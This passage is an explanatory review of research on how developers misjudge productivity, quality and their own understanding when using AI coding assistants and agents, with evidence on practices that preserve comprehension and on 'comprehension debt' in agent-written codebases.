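Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. A simplified version with one stage shows how strong this limit is. If code *C* and human effort *H* have equal weight, output is

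*Y* = (½*C*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

If both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues show how developers could misjudge their output, but they did not ask developers how productive they felt, so their study isn't direct evidence of misjudgment. A developer whose commits have almost tripled could easily believe that she is delivering nearly three times as much. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because one release can contain far more than another. The study also covers little of the software companies build for internal use.

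New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces that researchers examined, with little change in the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good apps may need more time to find users.

### Judging quality

In an early experiment, reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, security-related programming tasks. Participants who had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

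Developers who use AI may no longer write less secure code than those who don't. In an experiment by Jost and colleagues, developers with Gemini did about as well as those without AI, or better. But developers' confidence was still a poor guide to how secure their code was.

Experienced developers can misjudge their speed and still maintain the quality of their work. In METR's first trial, 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and all of them said they submitted only high-quality changes. These claims seem broadly right. After other contributors reviewed the changes, the developers spent an average of 15 minutes on further work for changes made with AI and 9 minutes for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues also saw no obvious difference in quality. These developers knew their projects very well, and checking the AI's code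 was part of what slowed them down.

People who know less about the work may not realise what they have missed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who left a silent defect in their code were still confident in it. This shows that confident people are often wrong, but to judge whether confidence is still a useful signal, we would also need to know how confident participants were when their code was right.

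Some evidence suggests that people's opinions of speed and quality go together. In *AI Tools in Software Development* (2026), developers who thought AI made them more productive also tended to think it improved their code. The tools may have helped with both, or a good impression of one may have affected their judgment of the other. The study measured only perceptions, so it can't separate these explanations. Developers don't approve of everything, however. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* found that studies often reported negative assessments of the AI itself, even though most other outcomes were positive.

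There is less evidence for writing and data analysis. People overlooked many mistakes in the Accenture experiment and in the one on claims about an online shop, but they were not asked to estimate how many they had missed, which would be a more direct test of how well they judge quality.

### Judging one's own understanding

People are better at judging how well they understand AI-assisted code. After submitting their game, the students in the web game study rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the code and how easily they could add features without AI. Balepur and colleagues compared these ratings with the students' scores.

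Participants' ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores on the comprehension questions (an adjusted R-squared of 0.33, or a correlation of almost 0.6). Their ratings of how easily they could add features accounted for about a fifth of the variation in their scores on the extension task.

Part of the correlation between students' ratings of their understanding and their scores may only show that students knew which tool they had used. The analysis combined both groups, and students who used an agent generally rated their understanding lower and scored lower. A student could have contributed to the correlation just by assuming she understood less because an agent had written the code.

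The bug hunt partly answers this objection. Before they knew about the planted bugs, 33 participants rated how well they understood the code they had written alone and with a chat assistant. Oertel and colleagues found that participants took about 20% less time per bug found for each extra point on the five-point scale, even after accounting for whether they had used the assistant to produce the code. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 35%.

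Of the 33 participants, 18 rated their self-written and chat-assisted code the same, 12 rated the self-written code higher, and 3 rated the chat-assisted code higher. On average, people took longer to find bugs in the chat-assisted code and missed more of them, so some participants may have overlooked a real difference.

The scale may also have hidden differences that participants noticed. Of the 66 ratings, 41 were 5s and 19 were 4s. A participant who understood both methods well, but one slightly better, might have given both a 5. In interviews after the bug hunt, all the participants agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. By then, though, they had taken the test and the researchers had told them its purpose.

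People who know they haven't fully understood or checked AI-generated work don't necessarily go back and do so. The students in the web game study recognised that the agent left them with a weaker understanding, but they still preferred it to the chatbot. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". Ten participants in the bug hunt admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and left any problems to "my future self". Superficial checking is reasonable for a small exercise that nobody will use again.

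### Right order, wrong level

People can know which parts of their work they understand best and still overestimate how well they understand all of it. The following invented figures illustrate this. The developer with the tournament form predicts how many questions she could answer about three parts of the code and then takes a test.

| Part of the code | Questions she expects to get right | Questions she gets right |
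|---|---|---|
| Layout of the form | 95% | 80% |
| Date checks | 85% | 65% |
| Saving to the database | 75% | 50% |

She ranks the three parts correctly, and the correlation between her predictions and her results is 1, but she overrates her understanding of every part by 15 to 25 percentage points. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not how far apart they are, so it would be the same if all her predictions were 20 points lower. The developers in METR's study made a similar mistake about time. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they still thought AI was saving them time when it wasn't.

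The ratings in the two studies of understanding can't be used to tell whether people overestimated how well they understood. Students who used the chatbot rated their understanding 4.2 out of 5 on average and answered 84% of the questions correctly. These figures aren't directly comparable, even though they look similar, because the students weren't predicting their scores when they rated their understanding. To measure overestimation, the researchers would have had to ask the students how many of the 12 questions they expected to get right.

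People may often overestimate how well they understand an agent's work, partly because they can take account only of the gaps they know about. If the developer never wondered what happens when two tournaments have the same name, she won't count this as a gap in her understanding. People may also have an easy standard in mind, such as understanding the code well enough to submit it. That might help explain why 73% of the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues claimed to understand their agents fully.

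Correctly ranking the parts of the code by how well she understands them is enough for the developer to decide what to study first. To decide when to stop, she also needs accurate estimates of her scores. If she rereads only the parts where she expects to score below 80%, she will study the database code and skip the date checks, although she would get about a third of the questions about the date checks wrong.

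## Ways of delegating that preserve understanding

The developer could fill the gaps in her understanding by studying the code after the agent finishes. She could also delegate in a way that leaves fewer gaps. People have proposed many ways of doing this, but researchers have tested only a few.

### Learning a library with and without AI

The best-known evidence that it matters how people use AI comes from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 developers to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer while other functions run. Half the developers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution on request. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz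 on the library without AI.

The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not the 17 implied by the averages.

AI saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The time limit may have hidden part of the saving, since four people without AI ran out of time on the second program and everyone with AI finished. In a pilot with 20 people, AI had clearly saved time, but the people without it often got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study.

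The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors while working, and the typical developer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to debug by resolving these errors, and some participants in the bug hunt by Oertel and colleagues believed the same. This is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin did not vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

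These developers knew a quiz was coming, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, so expecting a test didn't close the gap. But the researchers told them to work as fast as possible and paid everyone a flat $150, so they had little reason to stop and study.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 developers with AI into six patterns.

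| What they did | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from the assistant, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
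| Repeatedly asked the assistant to debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the average without AI. They also took about a minute less than the other twelve. These results may not show that people can use AI and learn just as much if they ask the right questions.

The study can't show this, because Shen and Tamkin did not assign anyone to a pattern. The people who kept asking the assistant to debug may have been the ones who found Trio hardest. The 86% comes from only two people. It is also unfair to compare the better half of the AI users with everyone in the other group, because the better half of that group would have scored above 67% too. In its summary, Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis draws no causal link, but also says that how someone used AI "influenced how much information they retained".

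### Knowing a library and knowing one's own code

The Trio quiz tested knowledge that developers could use in other programs, whereas the web game study asked students about the code they had just submitted. Balepur and colleagues distinguish learning a skill from understanding one's own work, and a person can do one without the other. The developer with the tournament form may know web forms well and still not know that her site treats "Spring Cup" and "spring cup" as different tournaments.

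The kind of knowledge she needs depends on the job. She loses little by not learning a library she will never use again, but she will need to understand her own site whenever she wants to change it. Some of the experiments below measured general skill and others measured knowledge of a particular program, so a practice that helps with one may not help with the other.

### Before the agent starts

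The table lists seven practices in the order the developer would use them.

| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Decide what she must understand | Only advised |
| Predict the design before seeing it | Tested by experiment, with a promising but uncertain result |
| Ask for small pieces | Only advised |
| Review each file | Supported by correlation |
| Question the agent about its reasons | Supported by correlation, with some contrary evidence |
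| Change something by hand | Only advised |
| Explain the result without looking | Tested by experiment only with the code available |

Much of the advice comes from working programmers. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, most of them practitioners' articles. One source recommends that people stay closely involved in code for logins, payments, deleting data and restructuring databases. Another accepts a shallower understanding of prototypes that nobody will keep, which seems sensible as long as they are actually thrown away.

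*Understanding is the new bottleneck* (Litt, 2026) offers a different basis for deciding what to understand. Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, expects agents to keep getting better at checking their own work, so people will have less need to understand the work in order to check it. He thinks a better reason to understand it is "to participate", because people need a good grasp of a project to come up with ideas for what to do next. The programmer Simon Willison, who heard the talk the essay is based on, wrote that this framing particularly resonated (Willison, 2026). By this standard, the developer should know how her site represents a tournament, but might not need to know how the form positions its buttons.

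Once the user has decided what matters, she could predict how the agent will build it. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment, which compared seven ways of making students engage with AI-written code before using it. A control group just saw the code with an explanation. The 82 participants came from a university course on data structures.

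The most successful method hid the code and asked students multiple-choice questions about what the program should do next, revealing the matching line after each answer. When they later wrote similar programs without AI, these students averaged 58.3, compared with 31.5 for the control group. Each group had only ten or eleven people, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.058, against a threshold of 0.007 adjusted for seven comparisons). The method also raised the average task time from about 10 minutes to about 15.

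In a second experiment with 42 students, a revised version of this method made students' estimates of their own ability more accurate without increasing mental load. The method might reduce the overconfidence that leads people to stop studying too early.

Both experiments tested general programming skill, and the questions led students towards a solution the AI had already chosen, whereas the developer would have to come up with the design herself. Some practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues suggest sketching a solution before asking the AI, or writing the function names and data types and letting the AI fill in the rest. Nobody seems to have tested whether either approach helps people understand an agent's finished work.

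The advice to ask for small pieces has not been tested directly either. One programmer quoted in the review never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. The web game study linked shorter files to better understanding, but that finding concerns the total amount of code rather than the size of each delivery. Splitting a job into ten pieces also means stopping to review ten times, which makes using an agent less convenient.

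### During the review

The evidence for reviewing each file is the correlation in the web game study. Several tools try to make this kind of reviewing easier.

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a graph that shows the main parts of a program and how they work together. The graph updates as the agent works and marks the parts that have changed. Sixteen developers used a coding agent to add features to an existing text-formatting program, eight with the graph beside the chat and eight with only the chat. They completed three 15-minute tasks, each building on the last, and then took a test on the code. During the test, they could look at the project but couldn't ask the agent anything.

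| Median result | With graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of the features they had added (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Points for relationships between parts (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Points for exact code locations (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra time on later tasks compared with the first | 0.4 min | 4.5 min |
| Mental demand (0 to 6) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the agent (4 to 20) | 17 | 18 |

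The graph made almost no difference to the main comprehension score. It may have made people better at seeing relationships between parts and worse at knowing where the code was, but both differences could be due to chance. The graph was also open during the test, so some people may have read the relationships off the screen. The clearest difference was that developers without the graph slowed down as the program grew, while those with it mostly did not.

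Every developer passed all the automated tests on all three tasks, but the typical developer in each group earned only about a third of the points for understanding the features they had added. Even with a better view of the code, all eight graph users admitted accepting some changes without really checking them.

Litt uses a written explanation instead. An agent writes a document that gives background on the existing system, states the purpose of the change, and then walks through the code in a sensible order. Litt reads this before the diff. *Cognitive Tours*, by Storey (2026), presents a related tool that guides people through user needs, design decisions, code and tests. Storey proposes an evaluation but doesn't report one, so both approaches are only advice for now.

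The reviewer can also question the agent. The two highest scorers in Shen and Tamkin's table asked about the code after getting it. But asking for explanations isn't enough. Of the 25 AI users with screen recordings, 21 asked for at least one explanation, and the AI group still scored poorly. In the web game study, asking for explanations wasn't associated with better understanding either.

Specific questions may work better than broad ones. Asking the agent "Why do you check the dates before saving?" makes the developer think about the order of two steps, while asking it to "explain the whole project" may only get her another summary to skim. She still needs to check the answer, because an agent can invent a convincing reason. Developers can also ask the agent to check its own work, but among the ten experienced developers observed in *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026),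 those who did this most often spent the least time testing for themselves.

Changing some of the code by hand might force a reviewer to work out how it fits together. Practitioners recommend reorganising generated code or typing in the agent's suggestions, but typing alone seems to do little for understanding. Shen and Tamkin found no notable difference in quiz scores between nine people who pasted the assistant's code and nine who retyped it. Those who retyped it took about as long as people who worked without AI.

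Kazemitabaar and colleagues also had one group type over the AI's code line by line. This took about 17 minutes, compared with 10 for the control group, and one student found it "extremely annoying". Typing over the code was not among the three highest-scoring methods, but putting scrambled lines in order was, with an average of 54.1. That result wasn't significant either. The difference in scores suggests that working out the logic helps more than typing the characters. Neither study asked people to change how a finished program behaves, which is closer to what the developer would do.

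Litt took part in another way when moving a personal website to a new framework, by asking Claude to build a control panel that ran the move one step at a time, with the old and new sites side by side. Litt felt that this was much faster than doing the job by hand and gave a similar understanding, though nobody has measured whether it did.

### Explaining the code before accepting it

The strongest experimental result comes from making people explain code before they can use it. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026), 78 novices built a web application for choosing courses. A third worked without AI, a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used the same model with an "Explanation Gate" that imposed this requirement.

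The gate blocked each sizeable piece of AI-written code until the participant explained why it worked. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 1 to 5. Participants who scored below 3 got guiding questions and had to try again. They passed after an average of 2.4 attempts, and most of the rejected explanations just repeated the prompt or the names in the code.

The experimenter then turned off the AI and planted a bug in each application. The page now showed a course as added without waiting for the database to confirm it, so the course could disappear when someone refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

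| | No AI | AI | AI with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to build the application | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Average score for the application | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Participants who repaired the bug | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The gate raised the repair rate by 38 percentage points. Because the groups were small, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 14 to 63 points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is very uncertain. People with the gate also kept most of the gains in speed and quality that AI gave over working by hand.

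However, the gate may have prepared people for this particular bug. Its questions repeatedly covered how the code handled updates, and one sample passing answer described waiting for the database to confirm a change before updating the page. A bug in another part of the application, such as the check for clashing classes, would have been a tougher test. The extra 16 minutes people spent with the code may also have helped, regardless of how they used the time. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that experienced programmers might find the gate purely a nuisance.

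Even without the gate, the six people who repaired the bug had asked the AI an average of 4.2 questions about its code, compared with 0.4 for the twenty who failed. This supports the advice to question the agent, but those who asked more may already have been better programmers.

Litt applies a similar rule voluntarily. Each explanatory document ends with five questions about the change, and Litt won't send code to colleagues without passing the quiz. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues proposes setting up the agent to block changes until the developer can explain them.

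There seems to be no trial of such quizzes with professional developers. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested a method in which students answered three to five short questions about the code before using it, but it was not among the three most successful methods. Their system revealed the answer after three failed attempts, whereas the gate stayed shut, which may partly explain why the gate did better. The two experiments also measured different things, since Kazemitabaar and colleagues had students write new programs and Sankaranarayanan had them repair their own.

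People using the gate could read the code while they explained it. Explaining it from memory, which for now is only advice, would be harder and might reveal gaps that people can hide by paraphrasing what is on the screen.

### Time, annoyance and preference

Of the people who used the gate, 72% initially called it annoying or an obstacle. But 64% of those who later repaired the bug said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look.

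People who skip these practices may not notice any harm at the time. One student in the sports website study by Qiao and colleagues passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension. The student described the job as "copy and pasting the first solution it gave, which was the correct one". Some of Shen and Tamkin's AI users regretted not paying more attention to the library, but only after taking the quiz.

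It is also unclear how often users benefit from the extra effort. Shen and Tamkin, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, and Sankaranarayanan all tested people after taking the AI away. A developer who still has her agent could ask it to repair the missing courses, and a current model could probably do it. In Chou and colleagues' study, the graph users worked at a steadier pace, which is some evidence that a comprehension aid can help while the agent is still available, though it comes from only 16 people.

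Most people would probably not give up agents for the sake of understanding. In the web game study, students who had used the limited chatbot rated their preferences for future tasks at 3.9 out of 5 for an agent, 2.7 for the chatbot, and 4.1 for the option of switching between the two. The developer could do something similar by writing the date rules herself and leaving the layout to the agent. Several practitioners recommend dividing the work this way, but nobody seems to have tested how much it helps people understand the whole.

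## Comprehension debt: how gaps in understanding build up

Comprehension debt, also called cognitive debt, builds up when a developer repeatedly accepts features from an AI agent without understanding them. Accepting one feature this way, such as a tournament form on a website, seldom does much harm, because she can read the code when she next has to change it. But if she does this with every feature for a year, she may not know any part of the site well enough to make sense of the others.

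### Where the idea comes from

Cunningham (1992), in *Technical Debt*, compared releasing the first version of a program to borrowing money: "A little debt speeds development so long as it is paid back promptly". Programmers repay the debt by rewriting the code, and the interest is the extra time they spend on code that isn't quite right. Cunningham warned that unpaid debt could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

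The other half of the idea is older still. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main thing programmers produce is a theory of the program in their heads, rather than its text. This theory lets them explain how the program relates to the world and why each part is as it is, and work out how to meet a new demand. Naur doubted that anyone could write it down completely. A program can therefore keep running after its team has gone, even though nobody left can change it sensibly.

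Comprehension debt combines the two ideas, since the team borrows against its theory of the program. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) credits the term to the software developer Jason Gorman. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026), a widely read essay, defines it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone understands. Osmani thinks this is more dangerous than technical debt, because messy code slows people down and so they notice it, while code that nobody understands can look clean and pass its tests.

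Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, divides the problem into three. The examples in the table are invented.

| Debt | Where it lies | Example on the tournament site |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The code | Three copies of the date check, which someone has to change separately |
| Cognitive | People's heads | Nobody knows that the entry fees depend on the date check |
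| Intent | Specifications, tests and other records | No record of whether the site should allow one-day tournaments |

The division is useful because AI may affect the three kinds of debt differently. An agent can merge the copies of the date check in a minute, so technical debt may fall while the other two grow. Those two also make each other worse, because new colleagues can't learn the rules without a record of them, and people who don't know the rules can't write them down. Storey adds that a team should record its intentions when it makes a decision, because recovering them later can be impossible.

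### A gap is a debt only if the work requires the knowledge

In their working definition, Tavantzis and colleagues compare the understanding available to a person or team with the understanding "required to perform current or future software engineering work". A web page that someone generates for a party and deletes the next day adds to the debt under Osmani's definition but not under this one, because no future work will require anyone to understand it.

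The word "available" matters too, because the developer's ignorance of the payment code isn't a debt for the team if a colleague understands it. Storey points out that no single person ever understood all of a large system. A review, *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), concludes that heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily create a large debt, but a single critical component that nobody understands can.

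People don't know what future work will require. Suppose the developer could study each of ten new features in an hour, but will later have to change only two of them. Studying all ten now takes ten hours. Waiting until she knows which two she needs takes two hours, plus any time the delay adds. Waiting takes less time overall unless learning a feature late takes more than five times as long as learning it now, which might happen in an emergency. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues describes ten-minute fixes turning into four-hour investigations when nobody understands the system.

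### How a gap becomes a failure

Suppose the agent makes the tournament form reject one-day tournaments, because the site's calendar can't display an event that starts and ends on the same date. The developer knows about the calendar, so the rule makes sense to her and she accepts the form. The agent doesn't give the reason in the code or the summary.

Two months later she asks the agent to add entry fees. It charges players per night, which works because every tournament lasts at least one night. Then she leaves the club. An organiser asks her successor to allow one-day tournaments, and he has an agent remove the rule that prevents them. The form works and the tests pass. A week later, players are entering for free and events are missing from the calendar, and nobody knows why.

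Some evidence supports the separate steps in this story. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students who had built software with agents. The median student had read 30% of the agent's code before committing it, and 55% of students said they could not modify the code without the agent. Seventeen felt responsible for defects in the code, but six of them said they could not modify it alone. These figures are the students' own estimates, and some students blamed pressure to reach a required amount of code.

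*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found that professional teams sometimes knowingly accepted code they did not understand because it worked. One developer said, "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." The reasons behind the code may also be lost, because an agent's working context disappears when its session ends unless somebody saves it.

Later work on the code may also be done by an agent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that the same agent makes 69.6% of the later fixes to changes that agents contributed. In human teams, when an author leaves, experienced colleagues usually take over the code because they learned something about it while working alongside the author. When an agent both writes and fixes the code, no colleague has learned about it in this way.

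The people who understand a project may also become harder to replace. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* that after GitHub Copilot arrived, core developers in software projects reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. More of the checking then depends on a few people, who have less time to write code themselves.

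Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) suggest in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that when an expert on an important system leaves an AI company, the people who extend that system should have about two months to show that they understand it, or stop extending it. They quote staff who already notice gaps in their own understanding. One OpenAI researcher wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A few quotations can't show how common this is, but these come from people who know the tools unusually well.

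In the last step, something fails and nobody can diagnose it. In a course Storey taught, one student team stalled in week eight, when simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This is a single case, and inexperienced teams also got stuck before AI.

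### Signs of comprehension debt

Storey and the practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues describe several signs a team can look for, though each could have another cause.

| Sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Developers avoid changing certain parts of the system | The code there is fragile, and they understand this well |
| Changes have effects that their authors did not expect | The project has too few tests |
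| New colleagues take a long time to become useful, and nobody can tell them why things are as they are | The earlier developers left no records, with or without AI |
| All questions go to the same person | That person is the appointed specialist |
| The team takes longer to recover from failures | The system has grown |
| Reviewers confirm that tests pass but don't discuss the logic | The changes have become more routine |

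A more direct check is to pick files that change often and see whether two engineers can explain each one. One source in the review recommends doing this every quarter. It takes little time and can expose a gap before a failure does.

### What practitioners and students report

Tavantzis and colleagues give the broadest account of how practitioners see the problem. Of their 76 sources, 58 were articles by practitioners and 11 came from companies or vendors. The sources attribute the problem to fast code generation, shallow reviews, deadlines and undocumented reasoning. They describe developers who can't explain code they have merged, avoid parts of the system they no longer trust, and feel anxious about it. Some dispute that AI is the cause, and one calls cognitive debt "a human problem that AI amplifies".

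This evidence shows what the problem looks like to people who have it and suggests causes worth testing, but it can't show how many teams have it. The search terms included "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so the search was unlikely to find developers who delegate everything and have never regretted it. The sources also aren't fully independent, because many of the articles respond to a blog post about cognitive debt that Storey wrote in February 2026. Publication peaked the following month. Tavantzis and colleagues, who include Storey, left out articles that merely restated the post. They also did not count how often each theme appeared, because the counts would be weak evidence about developers in general.

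Ahmad's evidence is closer to the work itself. It consists of 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden, who spent eight weeks building apps in teams of four to six. Most used chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Ahmad found four ways in which debt built up:

- Students added code without knowing why it worked. One later wanted to change such code and had "a really hard time to even understand" its simplest syntax.
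- The AI could not see the project, so its answers did not fit. Students then had to adapt code they did not understand.
- Students came to rely on the AI and stopped reading documentation or working through errors themselves.
- They knew too little to notice when the AI was wrong.

Ahmad also found students who used AI to reduce the debt. They asked it to explain code, or rewrote its code before using it.

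Students wrote the diaries during the project and were not graded on them, so they had little reason to hide their confusion. But Ahmad did not test their understanding or include a comparison group that worked without AI. A beginner who can't follow the syntax of a new language might have had the same trouble with code from a textbook or a teammate.

A survey of industry by the research firm Coleman Parkes had a similar result. It found that agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it, as InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports. Undo, which commissioned the survey, had an interest in the result because its business is using AI to find the causes of software faults.

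### When does the time saved run out?

The bug-finding study by Oertel and colleagues gives a rough estimate of comprehension debt. Using a chat assistant saved participants an average of 610 seconds when producing a short method, but they later took about 30 seconds longer to search it for bugs. If every later inspection took that much longer, it would take about 20 inspections to use up the time saved. Few short methods are inspected that often, so if time is the only measure, the assistant is clearly worth using.

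Participants also missed more bugs, however. For each bug present, the chance of missing it was 8.5 percentage points higher in chat-assisted code. If an inspection covers *b* bugs and each missed bug later costs *c* seconds, the time left from the original saving after *n* inspections is

610 − *n*(30 + 0.085*bc*).

The table shows how many inspections use up the saving.

| Cost of each missed bug | One bug per inspection | Four bugs per inspection |
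|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 2 | Less than 1 |

The experiment had four bugs in each method, far more than most working code contains. But even with one bug per inspection, the result depends much more on how long a missed bug takes to put right than on the extra 30 seconds. A bug that spoils a month of invoices would probably take more than an hour.

The formula is more useful than its numbers, which come from participants who inspected each method once, soon after producing it. Someone who inspects the same code repeatedly learns it, so the extra time should shrink. The advantage of self-written code came mostly from memory, so it may also shrink as people forget what they wrote. But the gap might grow in a large system, where a fault in one file comes from a decision in another. An agent would also have saved more time than the chat assistant did,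 and might have left people knowing less. One-method tasks can't show which of these effects is largest.

### The case that people don't need to understand the code

Developers have always depended on code they don't understand. Hardly anyone who uses a date library has read it, and fewer still read the machine code a compiler makes from their programs, yet they build reliable systems. Managers, too, have always answered for work whose details they trusted others to know. On this view, agent-written code is one more layer that people can stop looking at, and it is no more cause for worry than a compiler is.

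Agents can also reduce how much understanding the work requires. A developer who can ask an agent to explain a function when it breaks has less reason to study it beforehand. If the agent can also repair the function, she may never need to understand it. Under Tavantzis and colleagues' definition, the debt then shrinks even though nobody has learned anything, because less understanding is required. Agents also make code easier to replace. Storey suggests having an agent rebuild a feature in a new way as one way to recover lost understanding, but a developer less worried about understanding could have the feature rebuilt without trying to learn how it works. Many projects end before anyone has to maintain them, so nobody has to fill the gaps in understanding.

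The best evidence for this side comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers. Their average rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

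The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, which suggests that less reading did not quickly lead to broken software. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is how He and colleagues interpret it, but weaker evidence that the company has no comprehension debt. Developers revert a change only if they notice that something is wrong with it, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain. They also estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody previously had time for, or new ones, and the data can't distinguish between the two. Nobody tested whether the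 developers understood their systems.

### What the comparison with compilers leaves out

A compiler translates decisions a programmer has already made, following the published rules of a programming language, while an agent makes decisions of its own. Osmani notes that two engineers who follow the same specification will produce systems that behave differently in many small ways, and some of those differences will matter to users. Popular libraries are a closer comparison, but they have maintainers who understand them and thousands of users who report faults, whereas only one club uses the tournament form.

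Having an agent explain code on demand has a similar limit. An agent can read the code and explain how it calculates the entry fees, and it might trace both faults in the tournament site within minutes. But the code doesn't show what the club thinks a one-day tournament should cost, and if that isn't recorded elsewhere, the agent has to ask or guess. Osmani makes the related point that nobody can write a test for behaviour that nobody thought to specify.

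Teams can also respond by handing maintenance back to the AI, which *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* lists with an effectiveness rating of 53.9%. Whether this works depends partly on how well agents build on each other's code, which two studies have tested.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of selected functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them, keeping only versions that passed the project's existing tests. Agents then attempted a further task, starting from either the rewritten code or the human original. They did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of messy code mostly did not explain the gap. The clearest signal was small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors. The models included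 Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are now old, and each attempted each task only once.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents chains of three changes to make in 50 Python projects. The agents made the second and third changes twice, once on top of human developers' earlier work and once on top of their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work, because of faults they had already introduced. Two-thirds of the time, their earlier code failed hidden tests for a previous change. When it passed all the earlier tests and the next task wasn't already solved, the agents did about as well as on human code (2.7 points better, with a confidence interval from 0.5 worse to 6.1 better).

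The studies seem to disagree about code that passes its tests: Patel and colleagues found a gap, and Pan and colleagues did not. The tasks differed, and most of Pan and colleagues' tasks were small, with a typical human solution changing 17 lines. Still, both results fit the explanation that later agents have trouble mainly when the earlier code behaves wrongly in a way nobody has noticed, and much less because it is untidy.

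This supports both sides of the argument. It seems that another agent can extend correct agent-written code without a person understanding every line. But someone has to know the correct behaviour well enough to write tests that would catch the hidden faults. Storey accepts that people may not need to understand the details of the implementation, so the remaining dispute is about whether anybody still needs to know what the system should do and why. The evidence so far suggests that somebody does.

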